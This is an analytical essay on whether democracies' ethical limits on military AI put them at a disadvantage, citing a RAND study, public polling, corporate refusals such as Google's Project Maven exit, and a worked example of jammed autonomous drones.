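Some people in defence argue that democracies limit their own use of military AI for ethical reasons while their rivals don't. The Air Force asked RAND a related question, whether China, Russia or the United States had ethical or cultural limits that an opponent could exploit. Between October 2017 and September 2018, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 29 experts, surveyed about 2,500 Americans online, and reviewed writing on Chinese and Russian military AI. They found no specific exploitable weaknesses in any of the three countries "at this time".

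Such weaknesses may still have existed, and the technology has changed enormously since. Morgan and colleagues thought China and Russia had fewer ethical concerns than the United States, particularly about their citizens' privacy. But they expected both governments to care about reliability and control. No leader wants a weapon that an enemy can hack, or software whose advice starts a war by accident. Morgan and colleagues suggested that China and Russia might worry about reliability and control even more than other countries, because their leaders insist on central control.

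The claim that democracies are at a disadvantage holds only if they follow stricter rules than their rivals and those rules hurt them in war. The first condition is less clear than people often assume, because the American directive doesn't prohibit any type of weapon in advance, and in 2026 the administration set out to adopt AI faster and remove suppliers' restrictions.

Public opinion may not constrain governments much either, because people seem to relax their objections when holding to them might put their own side at a disadvantage. The Americans in the RAND survey generally objected to autonomous weapons that kill people, but were more willing to accept them if American forces were losing, especially if the enemy was already using them. The 2025 Gallup poll showed a similar shift.

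Companies provide better evidence for the claim. Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018, and Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions in 2026. Chinese companies probably have less freedom to refuse, since their government has an official policy of "military–civil fusion", which Schmid and colleagues say brings civilian AI and the armed forces closer together. But American commanders were reportedly using Maven in the war against Iran eight years after Google left, and the Pentagon can buy models from Anthropic's competitors. The refusals may have caused delay and expense, but they didn't stop the United States from using AI in war.

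The second requirement depends on the rule and the battlefield. Suppose an army sends 100 drones to attack enemy vehicles, and jamming cuts off 60 of them from their operators. If a person must approve every strike, at most 40 drones can attack. If the other 60 may choose their own targets and are wrong one time in five, they will make 48 more attacks on enemy vehicles and 12 on other targets, which might include civilian cars and the army's own trucks.

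A strict approval rule would clearly put an army at a disadvantage here, and Ukraine's experience suggests that such jamming is realistic. But the American directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike, so the United States doesn't currently have this disadvantage. Some restrictions also help the army that adopts them. Testing the software until it was wrong only one time in 50 would protect civilians and the army's own trucks, and would waste fewer drones.

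Weak rules can hurt a military too, as Senator Gallego warned when he objected to the timetable for rewriting the directive. There is still no publicly documented case of a democracy losing a battle because it followed its own rules on military AI, though an army that lost for that reason might not disclose it.
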